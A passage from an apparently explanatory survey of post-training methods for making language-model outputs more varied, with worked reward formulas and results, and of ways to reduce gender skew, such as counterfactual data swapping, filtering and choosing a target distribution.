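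Stories were harder. When the models listed five keywords for a story title, DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. When the original Llama turned these keywords into full stories, the gain fell to 15% and the quality loss to 2.3%. Both gains are in distinct words, so the plots may have varied more or less.

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all the pairs but give them different weights:

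loss = δ × ordinary DPO loss for the pair

Here δ measures how far the winner is from the other answers to the same prompt, rescaled so that the most typical answer gets a weight of 0 and the average weight is 1. For example, four stories with average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 could get weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The stories came from a Reddit forum where many people write for the same prompt, and readers' votes decided which story won each pair.

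The best model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, was almost as varied as the Reddit writers, and its quality score was close to GPT-4o's. Five of the researchers compared sets of four summarised stories without knowing which model wrote them. They judged the new model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and they thought it contained the best story 68% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-4o's set.

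Most of this advantage may come from the Reddit stories rather than the weights. Compared with a model trained on the same stories with ordinary DPO, the new model produced more varied sets 62% of the time and less varied sets 26% of the time, and the difference in quality wasn't statistically significant. Judging each set by its best story also favours variety, because four different attempts are more likely to include a good one than four near copies.

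With at most four stories per prompt, quality fell, probably because too many winning stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but reduced variety somewhat. Chung and colleagues tested the method only on creative writing, so its drawbacks on other tasks are unknown.

### Rewarding answers for being different

Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly, because the model writes several answers to each prompt and a program can compare them. The simplest reward multiplies an answer's quality by its distance from the others. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such a bonus distorts the ranking of imperfect models. For example, an answer with a quality of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2 earns 0.18, while a mediocre but unusual answer with 0.5 for each earns 0.25.

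*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its measure of variety on a determinant, a number calculated from the table of similarities between all the answers. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if the answers are identical and 1 if they are unrelated.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method called MoDA, which gives credit for variety only to answers that are good enough:

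reward = a × quality + b × g × d − penalties

The distance d is how far an answer is from the most similar other answer in its group, so two near copies both score badly even if the rest of the group is varied. The gate g is 1 if the answer reaches a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b are fixed, and the penalties apply to excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting. During training, the prompt for each answer assigns the model a numbered role, such as "You are role 3", and the model learns to answer differently in each role.

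When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades before this training and 40 after it. The average distance between answers across four benchmarks rose from 0.164 to 0.419, but it hardly changed on the benchmark that asks for the title and abstract of a future scientific paper.

As well as increasing variety, the training raised average accuracy on seven general tests from 62.9% to 73.2%. But more than 80% of that increase came from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. The original model did far better on both when it could reason before answering, so the training may have done little more than improve how the model handles the format.

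With reasoning switched on, variety increased even more, from 0.174 to 0.695, but the quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39 and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. The gate also seems necessary, because a version rewarded only for variety was the most varied of all, but its accuracy fell sharply when it used the roles.

In the paper's example, each model was asked six times for a well-received book. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The trained model named six different books, but four had "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). The distance between embeddings increases when the answers name different books, but it may barely reflect this new pattern in the titles.

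*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found a similar problem in stories, whose emotional arcs and types of opening became less varied even after training meant to preserve diversity. If the diversity reward is based on embeddings, stories about a baker, a soldier and a whale can score well even if all three begin with the weather and end with a reconciliation. A hundred different platitudes could also score well if the reward model for quality doesn't penalize platitudes.

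Comparisons with base models also need to account for quality, because some of the variety in base models' output consists of mistakes. According to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), post-trained models can offer more useful variety than base models when compared this way.

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can preserve useful variety in a model's answers. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) collects solutions from the base model that use distinct approaches, then keeps training on them during reinforcement learning. The model became more accurate and kept most of the base model's correct strategies. On ambiguous questions, it covered both interpretations nearly twice as often as the best competing method.

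### Training a model to write the prompts

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, argue that rewarding creative answers is self-defeating, because it makes those same answers more common. They leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to write a short piece of guidance for each request. The reward for a piece of guidance is

reward = C × D_within × D_between × (three terms for the guidance itself)

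C is high when the resulting answers are good and differ from the model's usual ones. The next two terms are the average distance among these answers and their distance from answers written with other guidance. The last three keep the guidance varied, clear and specific to the request. Because the terms are multiplied, one very low score makes the whole reward low.

Out of 64 answers per NoveltyBench prompt, Albalak and colleagues' method produced an average of 22.8 that were good, new and different from one another. Two methods that trained the answering model directly averaged 16.4 and 7.6. The comparison somewhat favors Albalak and colleagues' method, because answers that differ from the model's usual ones raise the count, and only their method was trained to produce such answers.

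The guidance also worked on four commercial models that weren't involved in the training. They gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, with quality 0.5% to 4.6% higher. Their weights hadn't changed, so they could already produce the alternatives. This is further evidence that a better prompt can recover much of the variety that users don't normally see. A company could therefore make a chatbot's answers more varied without retraining its main model, though it would have to run a second model for each request.

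### Setting the mix of views in advance

All of these rewards favour answers that differ, without specifying how common each kind of answer should be. Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose as a remedy for default collapse, does specify this. It adds a second penalty to the usual objective:

average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the share of the model's answers that express each view, q is the share the developer wants, and λ is the weight of the new penalty. At the optimum, the share of each view is a compromise between the target and what ordinary RLHF would produce:

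p ∝ p_RLHF^(1 − α) × q^α, where α = λ / (λ + β)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would give the individualist answer 98% of the time (odds of 49 to 1), and the target is an even split. If the two penalties have equal weight (λ = β), α is one half and the share falls to 88% (odds of 7 to 1). If λ is nine times β, the share falls to 60%.

Dierking and colleagues also prove that the best solution changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, the proportions stay as RLHF would have left them. This keeps the loss of reward as small as possible, but if the model's individualist answers were all alike before, they will still be alike.

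One model selects the prompts the target applies to, and another rates where each answer falls between the two views. The method then pools the ratings from all the selected prompts and compares the overall mix with the target, because estimating the mix for each prompt would take many more samples. Dierking and colleagues think the overall mix is also the more natural target. But a model could meet a target of an even split by always giving individualist answers about work and collectivist answers about family, so everyone who asked the same question about work would get the same view.

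The tests of the method were small, covering two settings with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In both settings, training concentrated the model's answers on the rewarded side of one cultural contrast and moved the mix of answers on another contrast closer to its target. The tests leave open whether the model can still take either side when a user asks.

### Training against group skew

The same objective could, in principle, control the gender of nurses in the model's stories. A developer would set q to 50% women and 50% men, and training would make more of the nurses men. But the proof about views would apply here too. If the women comfort patients and the men give orders before training, they would still do so afterward, and the portrayal would be just as stereotyped despite the equal numbers.

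Counterfactual data can affect both. Developers take text about people and swap the gendered words, so that some of the nurses described as "she" become "he". In the invented corpus, where 80% of the nurses with a pronoun were "she", swapping the pronouns in a random half of the sentences would make the split even. Swapping all of them would reverse the imbalance, leaving 20% as "she". The rest of each sentence stays the same, so a sentence about a woman comforting a patient becomes one about a man doing so. If the swap catches every clue to gender, including names, the text gives the model no basis for portraying male and female nurses differently.

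Swapping gendered words also makes some true statements false. A biography of a queen becomes a biography of a king who never existed, and a page on pregnancy becomes nonsense. This is a reason to swap words only in selected passages, as *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni et al.) does to reduce gender bias.

Filtering removes biased text from the training data. Brunet and colleagues used it to reduce gender bias in word embeddings with no significant loss on word analogies, but analogies are an undemanding test of what was lost. Many of the deleted articles were probably accurate, such as obituaries of male scientists, and a chatbot's users may want to know about those scientists. A filter against hostile text could also remove accounts by people who suffered hostility, leaving the model with less information about them.

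Both methods affect what the model first learns. Fine-tuning against stereotypes acts later, and may change the model's answers more than its associations. Thaler and colleagues found that post-training brought OLMo's gender shares closer to even, but they measured those shares in visible text. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested still showed prejudice against text in an African American dialect, so training had evidently not removed every form of the association.

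Steerability recovered quickly in the experiments on cultural values, which also suggests that fine-tuning can hide a behavior without erasing it. A stereotype suppressed this way might return as easily, although the experiments did not include stereotypes.

Completely erasing the association between nurses and women would be a mistake. Without it, a model couldn't correctly say what share of nurses are women, or explain why men in the profession sometimes feel out of place. The model should use the association where it is relevant and ignore it when writing a reference letter. Swapped text can't teach this by itself because it weakens the association everywhere, but training on examples of both kinds of task might.

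Fine-tuning can also make answers less helpful, and GPT-3.5's job suggestions for Black and Muslim trans women may be an example. If training penalises every specific statement about a group that might be a stereotype, vague statements are the least likely to be penalised, so the model replaces skewed answers with uninformative ones. An evaluation that measures only whether stereotypes have declined would count this as a success.

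### Which distribution should training aim at?

Each of these methods moves the model towards some distribution, even when its designers don't name one. The differences between these distributions matter a great deal when the model writes about people, though they are easy to miss when it writes jokes. The table shows how each method would tend to affect the gender balance of nurses in a model's stories.

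| Method | Share of nurses who are women |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on stories by many people | The share in those stories |
| Annotations | About the share in the pretraining text |
| Rewards for unusual or distant answers | Closer to half, if the measure of distance registers gender |
| Stance-distribution matching | Closer to whatever the developer chose |

Annotations therefore work well against repeated plots but poorly against stereotypes, because they preserve both the variety and the skew of the pretraining text. The collision ratio can't detect stereotypes, since a model that makes 90% of its nurses women has the same collision probability (0.82) as one that makes 90% of them men.

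If a model is trained to match the world as it is, anyone can check the result against statistics. This is clearly the right target for simulated surveys. But the statistics differ between countries and change over time, while a trained model keeps the figures it learned. A model that matches the statistics for American nurses in 2025 will be slightly wrong about British nurses and may be quite wrong about nurses in 2040.

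Equal shares avoid that problem and suit cases where the model is inventing people. Equal shares are easy to define for two genders, but for religions they depend on whether Catholics and Baptists count as one group or two. Lanchantin and colleagues want all good answers to have similar probabilities, which is reasonable for names. Applying this strictly to occupations would make the model produce astronauts as often as cashiers. An even split between two opinions can also mislead by making a fringe position look like half of a serious debate.

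The third possibility is to follow the user's context. A story set in a London hospital in 1950 should have mostly female nurses, and a story for a man who has just qualified as a nurse might well have a male one. In the formula for stance-distribution matching, this means using a different q for each prompt. Following context handles cases that no fixed share can, but only when the context contains the relevant information and the model can still act on it. Training that narrows the default can damage the model's ability to act on context.

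Using context can also bring the skew back. If a model infers from a user's name that she is a woman and suggests nursing rather than surgery, it has both adapted to her and stereotyped her. On matters of opinion, a model that adapts to its users may just tell them what they already believe. A developer could reasonably let the model use the preferences people state but stop it from guessing preferences from their demographic group. That is a judgement about fairness, and training can only implement it.

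Most requests contain no useful context. "Write a story about a nurse" doesn't specify a country, a year or a reader, so the model has to choose what kind of person the nurse is. The people who train the model are choosing how often the nurse will be a woman, even if they leave the training data unchanged.
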